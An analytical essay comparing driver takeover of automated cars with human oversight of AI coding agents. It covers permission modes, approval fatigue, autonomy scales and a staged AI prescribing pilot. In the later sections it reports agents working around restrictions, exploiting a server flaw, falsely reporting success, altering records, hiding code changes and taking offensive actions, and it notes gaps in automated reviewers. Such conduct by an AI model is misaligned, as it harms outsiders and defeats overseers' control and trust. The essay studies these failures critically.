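Drivers may not be ready to take over even when they choose the moment. In *Transition of Control*, Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema studied a "virtual tow bar" that let a simulated car follow another on the motorway by as little as a tenth of a second. Sixteen drivers switched it off themselves when they passed a sign, and the car dropped back to a safe distance before returning control. When the car in front braked shortly afterwards, they appeared to react more slowly than they had after driving by hand, even though they had already experienced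 the same braking once, which would normally make people faster. Two drivers didn't brake at all, and the researchers excluded them.

### Eight examiners in a traffic jam

Level 3 automation is based on the assumption that drivers will look away from the road when permitted. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (2026), a Dutch team including Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and De Winter reported giving this permission to eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners. A hidden professional driver took them through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself. The assessors sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the view ahead, and said what they were thinking during the drive.

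The team had told the assessors that they could take their eyes off the road, but they mostly kept watching. One briefly checked his phone, but the group went on looking in the mirrors and thinking about escape routes. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. They also took control 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic.

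Requests to take over bothered the drivers when they could see no reason for them. Some started looking for a hazard, and one wondered what they were doing wrong. Drivers need to know the reason for a request because a motorcyclist cutting in calls for a different response from a motorway that is about to end, and a plain alarm doesn't distinguish between the two.

These results do not show that Level 3 drivers in general stay alert. Assessors watch the road for a living, and two of them remarked that this was professional habit or that ordinary drivers would check less. Talking aloud about the traffic also makes it hard to stop thinking about it. The assessors had little chance to relax either, because by the team's figures the car made a new request about every seven minutes, in sessions that averaged a little over an hour.

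The result raises doubts about what such a system is worth to its owner. If takeover requests are that frequent, drivers may find it less tiring to keep watching the road than to switch their attention back and forth. They would then be using the Level 3 system they paid for as if it were Level 2.

### If nobody answers

United Nations Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems in the countries that apply it. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving while it waits and make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car can start this manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. It must also respond to an imminent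 collision by itself.

The regulation changes what many of the takeover experiments mean. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, a driver who ignored the alarm would hit the crashed cars. Under the regulation, the car should try to avoid that collision without waiting for the driver, just as the aircraft climbs away when its pilot is silent. If the driver responds slowly, the car should usually come to a stop.

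However, stopping on a road is a riskier default than climbing in the air. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres during the 10-second wait and another 35 while braking. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres and then 163, so it needs over half a kilometre of road that it can handle. It may also stop in a lane where other cars are travelling at 130 km/h.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that the regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes during the minimum-risk manoeuvre, which gives it a chance to leave traffic before it stops.

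More than 50 countries and other parties apply the regulation, but some manufacturers, including Mercedes-Benz and BMW, have been withdrawing their Level 3 systems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues say manufacturers cite weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Some manufacturers describe the withdrawal as a pause until they can bring Level 3 back or go straight to Level 4.

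### When no request comes

All of this assumes that the car detects when it needs help, which a Level 2 car may not do. Some cars warn the driver, but too late to be of much use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars that left their lane when their steering reached its limits. On average, one signalled the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it crossed the line, and the other 0.47 seconds before. If they had kept drifting at the same rate for 2.72 seconds, the average time a takeover takes, the first would have ended up about 0.8 metres over the line and the second about 1.7 metres.

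On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was on a motorway in Mountain View, California, using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. It steered out of its lane into the triangular area between the main road and an exit, sped up from 62 to about 71 mph, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The crash cushion in front of the barrier was in poor condition, as De Winter mentioned in the Delft debate.

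The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2020 that the car gave no collision warning and didn't brake, and that the driver neither braked nor steered away. A game had been active on his phone, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last 6 seconds. The board blamed the limitations of Autopilot, the driver's distraction and his over-reliance on the system, and said that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed. He had previously told his family that the car had veered towards the same spot, but he still didn't keep watching the road on the day of the crash.

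Six seconds is longer than the shorter time budget in Gold and colleagues' experiment, in which every driver at least reacted. But those drivers heard an alarm. Without one, drivers can use only the time left when they happen to look up. A driver with a hand on the wheel might have felt it turn, much as the loose-rein drivers had a hand on the stick when DLR's automation failed in the bend. Yet the board criticised Tesla for using force on the steering wheel to judge whether drivers were attentive, because people can hold a wheel without watching the road. This is a serious weakness in the horse metaphor, which treats tension in the reins as a sign of an engaged rider.

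Ford's BlueCruise, another Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, confirmed that BlueCruise was on just before both crashes.

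In early 2025, the regulator said that the car's adaptive cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary objects detected from far away when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more. This was meant to stop the car from braking for things that aren't there, since a car that brakes hard for every road sign is also dangerous. But it leaves the driver to spot a stopped vehicle in the dark, realise that the car isn't going to slow down, and get both hands back on the wheel.

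## How AI agents are given more or less autonomy

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running code or sending messages. Someone has to decide which actions it may take alone and when it must stop and consult a person. Coding agents, which write and run software on their users' computers, are a good example because their makers publish detailed descriptions of the settings that control this. Two widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

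### Prompts, rules, plans and sandboxes

The most cautious way to let an agent do real work is to approve each action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

Users can also approve some kinds of action in advance. One Claude Code mode lets the agent edit files in its working folder without asking, and users can write rules that allow or forbid particular commands. A rule that forbids a command applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks.

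Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area that the computer's operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what the agent can do from when it must ask. By default, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder, but it asks before it changes anything outside the folder or goes online. OpenAI also offers an "untrusted" policy, which makes Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set, and a "never" policy, which stops it from asking at all. A user can combine "never" with a read-only sandbox, so that the agent works without interruption but can't change anything.

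A third option is to review a plan beforehand. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the files and proposes what to do, and the user can edit the proposal, send it back or approve it. Approval also changes the mode, since the user chooses whether to check each edit or let the agent proceed without those checks. This design makes a classic mode error possible. Shift+Tab normally exits plan mode, but when the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan.

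Finally, the user can let the agent work and review the results afterward. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent's changes on a separate branch (a parallel version of the code) and saving snapshots often so that mistakes are easy to find and reverse. This works well for changes to files, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code has increasingly relied on another AI model, instead of the user, to approve its actions. In auto mode, now the default for most interactive sessions, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for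 approval. Codex has a similar reviewer, but users have to switch it on.

### Operators, approvers and observers

Researchers have proposed several scales for an agent's autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a scale can be based on how well the agent performs, the agent's role or the user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels based on the user's role.

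| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, or suggests actions and waits | Is in charge throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
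| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent | Answers the agent's requests |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, and works around obstacles | Can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate the levels with one example, a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At Level 2, the user keeps the data analysis and delegates the reading to the agent. At Level 4, the agent shows its plan without asking for comments, then stops when a website requires a login. At Level 5, the user receives a finished report.

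The AI model, its tools and the computer are the same in all five versions. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the autonomy scale to help companies sort their own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

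The SAE levels for cars also define the human's role, but they are numbered differently. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 is closest to SAE Level 3, because in both the human can do something else until a request arrives. The car's user then has to take over driving within seconds, while the AI agent's approver usually only has to answer a question, and the agent can wait.

At SAE Level 2, the machine does the driving and the human must catch mistakes it hasn't detected. The user roles defined for AI agents include no clear equivalent. An approver responds to requests and an observer may read the log, but neither role, as defined, requires the person to keep watching. Someone who turns off approval prompts while an agent works on important files has roughly the same job as a Level 2 driver, and may not realise it.

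The SAE scale also ties most of its levels to conditions, such as certain roads. Feng and colleagues address conditions separately by proposing "autonomy certificates". An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed.

Their suggested test for the certificate is less convincing because it partly measures skill, which they had wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Evaluators would run the agent on a set of tasks without human help, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until its success rate passed a threshold. An agent that never asks for anything and fails at half its tasks would not qualify for Level 5, even though its user cannot intervene.

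### What experienced users do

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the use of full automatic approval was about 20 per cent among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40 per cent among those with 750 or more. The interruption rate was 5 per cent at around 10 sessions and about 9 per cent among experienced users.

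These two trends are compatible because users who switch off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users therefore seem to be moving from checking each step to monitoring the work, much as a rider lets out the reins. However, the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. Some of the difference may also arise because people who never learned to trust the tool probably stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

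The median turn, the time the agent works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. These figures predate auto mode, which Anthropic designed partly to allow longer runs.

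The 45 minutes isn't directly comparable to an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that a model could complete tasks of about five hours. The five hours is how long the task would take a person, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study. An agent might finish such a task in 20 minutes, so the gap between the two numbers isn't evidence that users are holding it back.

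The agent also stops on its own. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by ai-agent-economy, highlights the finding that Claude Code paused for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging if the agent asks about the right things, but it has no reason to ask when it is confidently wrong.

### Saying yes 97 per cent of the time

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. The company suggested that many people were approving the prompts by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

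The approval rate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's users were careful, because most of the requests may have been fine, and a careful person and a careless one could easily have the same rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of real requests from Codex. Anthropic's users therefore refused about three times as large a share of requests as OpenAI's reviewer did, though the products and users differ.

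Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it only as a coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, including 6 whose commands the classifier let through. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved.

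So both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. If a person had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Mackworth found a similar decline in people watching for rare events, and dangerous commands are rare in ordinary use. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval, and the automated reviewer rejected 7 of them. A human reviewer would see about a hundred prompts for each one worth refusing.

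Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Developers might check a command more carefully if it could wipe out their work, but they would have to be much more careful to match the classifier, and many have chosen not to check at all. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users in the terminal had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, for instance any program written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found one user whose rules always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts.

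Automated reviewers have gaps too. OpenAI's reviewer missed nearly 10 per cent of test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and it never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. An agent may also treat a boundary as an obstacle to get around, as some have in real incidents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems that customers use.

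Users push back on plans more than on individual commands, which suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of their attention. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, though, and a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

### Moving a customer database

Suppose an engineer uses Claude Code to move 200,000 customer records into a new database that stores phone numbers in a different format. With a tight rein, the engineer gives one instruction at a time and keeps the agent in Manual mode. With a loose rein, the engineer sets the whole task, approves a plan and leaves the agent in auto mode.

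| Step | Tight rein | Loose rein | What brings the human in on a loose rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the old database | The human decides what to look up and sees each query | The agent decides, and the human can follow a running log | The agent needs a password |
| Plan the move | The human sets the order, with suggestions from the agent | The agent proposes, and the human sees the whole plan | The plan needs approval |
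| Write the conversion script | The human approves each edit and sees the changed lines | The agent decides, and the human can read the changes later | Usually nothing |
| Test it on a copy | The human starts each test, sees the result and chooses the fix | The agent tests, fixes and repeats, and the human sees a summary | A question from the agent, or repeated blocks |
| Run it on the live database | The human approves the exact command | The human decides, after seeing what the classifier blocked | Auto mode blocks production migrations by default |
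| Delete the old database | The human decides after checking the new one | The human decides, and has to name the database | The classifier blocks the deletion |

On the tight rein, almost every action triggers a handover because the agent stops at each prompt. On the loose rein, only a few actions do, and the classifier accepts the engineer's permission only if the message names the action and what makes it dangerous. That permission normally covers the action once.

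Suppose that 1,900 phone numbers don't fit the new format. An engineer who keeps the agent on a tight rein sees the failed test and may recognise them as foreign numbers. If the rein is loose, the agent might decide they are typing errors and have the script leave those fields blank, so that the next test passes. When the engineer approves the live run, the request shows the command that starts the script, but not the step in the script that erases the numbers.

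Control passes to the human only at the dangerous step, two steps after the mistake. The classifier had no grounds to block the mistake itself, because blanking a field in a test copy is neither destructive nor irreversible. A better plan would require the agent to stop and list any records it can't convert. The engineer can also state this as a limit in the conversation. Claude Code's classifier treats such limits as grounds for blocking, but it can lose one if the software drops the message while condensing a long conversation, so a written rule that forbids an action is safer.

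The prompts have a safe default. If the engineer has gone to lunch, the command doesn't run and the old database keeps working. But an agent that stops halfway through the live run may leave some customers in one database and some in the other while people continue to place orders. As with an aircraft that can't just stop, somebody has to prepare a way to recover in advance, for instance by keeping the old database ready to resume.

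The tight rein and the loose rein are both forms of traded control, because the engineer and the agent take turns and one waits while the other acts. They switch every minute or so on the tight rein and every hour on the loose rein. Manual mode isn't quite a tight rein if the agent picks the commands and the engineer only accepts or refuses them, because the engineer can block the next action but doesn't choose it. The engineer and the agent also trade control when the engineer approves a plan at the start of a task or reviews the finished work at the end.

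Feng and colleagues' collaborator role comes closer to shared control, but only when both parties work on the same thing. The engineer and the agent share the task in de Winter and colleagues' sense if they edit the same script together and see each other's changes live, but they divide the labour if the engineer checks the phone numbers while the agent converts the addresses. An engineer who types while the agent continually suggests the rest of the line is a borderline case, because the agent contributes throughout but each suggestion takes effect only when the engineer accepts it.

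### A hundred acne prescriptions

A pilot program in Utah raises an agent's autonomy in stages. On 5 October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It can choose only among preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Like a sandbox, these restrictions limit the damage a mistake can do.

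ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs slightly, describing one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

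To move up a stage, the AI has to agree with physicians in 95 per cent of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. These are reasonable conditions, but 100 patients can show only so much. If the AI makes errors at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one error in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one error in 100 cases is 63 per cent. There is therefore a 37 per cent chance that the first stage would look perfect. The calculation also works backwards. If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

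p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n.

| Cases reviewed | Error rate still possible if reviewers find none | Chance of at least one error if the true rate is 1% | The same if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Even with no errors in the first stage, the true error rate could therefore be as high as about 3 per cent. Five hundred clean cases would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent, which is good evidence against common mistakes. But if 1 patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none among 500. That may be acceptable for a face cream, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner.

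The 95 per cent threshold allows five disagreements in 100 cases. An AI that disagreed with physicians 8 per cent of the time would have about an 18 per cent chance of passing. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. If the true figure were exactly 96, the AI would fail the first stage by chance about one time in five. A disagreement isn't always an error, because two dermatologists might choose different creams.

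The formulas assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they caught only half, 100 cases with no errors found would be compatible with an error rate of 5.9 per cent. If they caught 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the figure would be about 22 per cent. Physicians reviewing a prescription have more time and training than someone clicking through prompts, and two physicians deciding independently should catch more errors. But they will also see a long run of cases in which the AI was right, which could make them less attentive.

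The cases may not be independent either. If the AI misreads photographs taken in dim light, it will get many of them wrong in the same way, and a first stage with few such photographs will barely test it. An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, partly addresses this problem by restarting the review for each class of drug, so a good record with blood pressure pills doesn't give the AI more autonomy with antidepressants. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that they review about 10 per cent after that.

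Later review may also come too late to stop a mistake from reaching the patient. In the first stage, a physician who spots a mistake can stop the prescription. In the second, the patient may have been using the cream for days before a physician reviews it. In the third, most mistakes will reach patients without any physician looking at them, unless someone reports a problem. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and made errors in 1 per cent of them, the sample would contain, on average, one of the ten errors.

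The state hasn't taken on responsibility for the results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the arrangement is not an endorsement, and it bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement lasts only 12 months. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device, which Utah can't waive.

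The conditions ABC News quotes all concern moving up a stage, but Claude Code's auto mode also goes back to prompting the user after repeated blocks. Nolla's pilot could use a similar rule, particularly for software updates. If the company replaced the underlying AI model during the third stage, the earlier cases would be weak evidence about the new model. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, the 10 per cent sample would take five months to produce another 500 reviewed cases.

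## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

Utah's staged pilot resembles the way a trainer starts a young horse, with each new task going one step beyond the last. Two recent works compare AI with horses directly, but neither includes an experiment to test the comparison.

Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024), in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, propose the horse as a model for using AI in workplaces from hospitals to customer service. They want AI to complement people instead of imitating them. They say that riders trust a horse when they can predict what it will do and understand why, so an AI system should behave consistently and let users see some of how it reaches decisions. They admit that chatbots such as ChatGPT do poorly on both consistency and transparency, and suggest narrower models trained on good data from a single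 field.

On training, they distinguish "taming", which limits the harm a powerful animal or system can do, from "habituation", which adapts it to the place where it will work. They also warn against giving a horse a task before it is ready, because this can set back its later progress. In their account, the horse may make some decisions within limits, but humans are responsible for the result, including those who never use the system themselves.

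That seems right, but they then recommend that people watch vigilantly for unpredictable behaviour, which Bainbridge had said people can't do for long. They also want AI systems to have room for trial and error, but an agent on the open internet may make its mistakes on somebody else's website rather than in an enclosed space like a horse's paddock.

An agent harness is the software that surrounds an AI model and lets it act. Claude Code, for example, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the Old French *harneis*, meaning armour and war gear, to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart. Software testers later used it for the scripts that run a program under controlled conditions. In de Macedo's analogy, the model is the horse, the task is the cart, and the harness is the tack that steers the model's power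 and stops it from bolting.

De Macedo uses the history to support a definition. To count as an agent harness, software must run a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result. It must also give the model tools, manage the text the model receives, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. It doesn't need a user interface, and the metaphor of horse, cart and tack includes no driver. The metaphor is therefore about containing power and says little about how a person and a machine might share control. The requirement for a control that doesn't depend on obedience is still useful. A rider can't outpull a horse, so the rider mostly uses reins to make requests, but the required control is more like a fence.

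### The argument in five premises

If the horse metaphor is going to guide the design of AI agents, agents have to resemble horses in the respects that make a loose rein safe. The argument needs these premises:

1. The agent slows down or stops when it is unsure.
2. The human continuously senses what the agent is doing.
3. The agent's actions are near-term, so a mistake soon shows.
4. The agent shares the human's interest in avoiding harm.
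5. The human can judge what the agent is doing and correct it in time.

If all five premises are true, a person can give an agent a loose rein and tighten it when necessary. The conclusion can still be true if one premise is false, because the others can make up for it. For example, a rider can manage a horse that never hesitates, as long as the rider feels where it is going and has time to turn it.

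### Does an agent stop when it is unsure?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when their instructions have gaps. It used 48 practical computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a folder, with part of the instructions blurred or removed. The gap could be in the goal, the context (such as which data source to use), or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. Five models each ran in four harnesses, three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Software then checked whether the agent had finished the intended task and kept to the original rules.

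| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
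| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the rules were missing, agents finished about as often as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every run they finished. This is a harsh test, because an agent can't obey a rule that nobody has mentioned, just as a horse wouldn't know that a field was private. The vague rules were a fairer test because they gave agents some sign of a restriction, and agents still broke one in more than half of the tasks they finished.

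The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues substituted the same agent's average result with complete instructions. This means that

gain = share of runs with a question × (success with complete instructions − success in the runs with a question)

The formula also gives a rough idea of how often agents asked. With missing rules, no run succeeded, so the whole 3.2-point gain came from substituted results. Dividing it by 76.5, the success rate with complete instructions, suggests that agents asked in about 4 per cent of runs. With a missing goal, the gain was 24.1 points, and the same division gives at least 31 per cent. The true shares will differ if agents asked mostly on easy or hard tasks, but the gap is wide. Agents ask much less often when they can carry on but perhaps shouldn't than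 when they can't tell what to produce.

The harness had more influence than the model on how often agents asked. Agents running in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of the runs with incomplete instructions, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent. This can't be treated as a general rule, because there were only four harnesses and one of them accounted for most of the difference. It does show that the tendency to ask isn't fixed in the model in the way that a nervous temperament might be fixed in a horse.

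Other studies support this. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with obstacles, such as contradictory information, that became apparent only as they worked. When the leading models had to decide whether to ask for help, none recovered more than a fraction of the performance they had with full information. Some never noticed the problem and were confidently wrong, some noticed it but made the mistake anyway, and some asked for help too broadly to be useful. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking the user questions during long tasks, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models differ widely in how they use it.

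Telling a model to ask when unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Training worked better, although they tested it only on question answering, where a mistake can't delete anything. *HiL-Bench* also reports that training improved a model's requests for help, and that the improvement carried over from one kind of task to another.

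An agent can also go round an obstacle that is perfectly clear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw on someone's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting at data behind a token or a fee, and evading the limits of a web-fetching tool. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's term for most of these, "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

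"Most" here refers to the cases Anthropic reported, not to how Claude usually behaves. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, and that staff searched the records for such cases. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

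The tasks in these cases were ordinary ones, such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer wording might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. It also says training can cause such failures, because a model rewarded for finding a loophole may learn that loopholes work and try them elsewhere. Horse trainers face a similar problem, since releasing the pressure at the wrong moment rewards the wrong response.

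So the premise does not hold as a general rule for the agents in these studies, though better training and a better harness can bring them closer to it. A horse's hesitation protects its rider because the horse hesitates without anyone having to specify the danger, whereas agents hesitate mainly over gaps that stop them from working.

### What could replace touch?

A rider steering with reins also feels through them what the horse is doing. A person supervising an AI agent that works in text and code gets no comparable feedback and can't read everything the agent processes. In AM-Bench, an average run with complete instructions processed about 107,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) within a five-minute limit. Much of that was probably the same material sent back to the model at each step, but a person reads only about 1,250 words in five minutes.

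The obvious substitute for rein tension is a running summary by the agent, but this is the agent's own account of events, whereas a rider feels the tension directly. De Macedo describes a familiar failure in which an agent hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. In simulated case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked at agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A summary can also mislead because of an honest mistake. An agent that wrongly believes a phone number is a typing error will report that it has corrected some typing errors.

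Records that the harness keeps automatically, such as the files changed, commands blocked, tests failed and tokens used, would be closer to touch. AM-Bench suggests that token use could be a sign of hesitation. When the context was vague, average use rose from 106,900 to 181,100 tokens, or 69 per cent, plausibly because agents were finding and comparing possible sources. A supervisor could notice such a rise even if the agent had asked nothing. But the increase was only 29 per cent when rules were missing, so the signal would be much weaker in the condition where agents broke the most rules. The supervisor would also have to know how many tokens were usual for the task, since tasks vary.

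Nobody seems to have shown that any such display helps a person catch an agent's mistakes. AM-Bench measures the agent and includes no supervisor. The nearest evidence comes from cars. Wald found that a leaning body helped drivers who had to monitor the automation but distracted those who were free to do something else. A stream of signals from a coding agent might likewise help users who have to monitor it and distract those who don't.

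The second premise also fails for now, because a user can look at what an agent is doing at any time but has to decide to look.

### Tasks that outlast the supervisor's attention

Goodrich and colleagues limited the horse-like part of their aircraft to near-term actions and left the route to a separate planner. An AI agent usually does both jobs, choosing the stages of the work and carrying them out. It may also build something that acts later, such as a script that runs at the end of every month. A rider can see within seconds that a horse has taken a wrong turn, but a fault in a script can go unnoticed for weeks.

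Long tasks raise questions that nobody could have settled at the start. The obstacles in *HiL-Bench* were of this kind, so users can't remove them by writing better instructions. Instructions can also get lost during a task, because the harness has to choose which parts of the growing record the model still sees. Huang and colleagues advise developers to make sure those parts include the requirements.

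The near-term premise is false for an agent given an afternoon's work. But the premise describes a design choice rather than a fact about AI. Like NASA's team, the designer of a coding agent can limit the work to short stages whose results someone can check, though this gives up some of the convenience that made people want an agent.

### The horse doesn't want to hit the tree either

A rider can read a map in a wood partly because a collision would hurt the horse too. Horse and rider have the same reason to be careful around trees, ditches and cliffs, though the horse may pass comfortably under a branch that knocks its rider off.

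An agent that deletes a customer database isn't hurt by it. Any caution it has comes from training and instructions, and the evidence on how well these work is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. But some models tried to stop the task, and Claude never concealed evidence of its actions or pursued any goal other than the exercise.

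Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The October cases did arise from ordinary tasks, but the company rates them as much less severe. In both sets of cases the agent pursued its assigned task at the expense of outsiders. This differs from the problem in an airliner, where the pilots can't see what the automation is set to do. A user who wants the data may be pleased to get it, and has no immediate reason to check whether the agent avoided paying someone for it.

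An agent may share its user's interest in finishing the task but lack a reliable interest in avoiding harm to others. The metaphor's premise is therefore weakest when the harm would fall on others, which is also when the user is least likely to intervene.

### Can the human judge and correct in time?

Agents have one clear advantage over cars, because most computer work can wait for a person to answer, and many mistakes can be undone if somebody has kept a copy.

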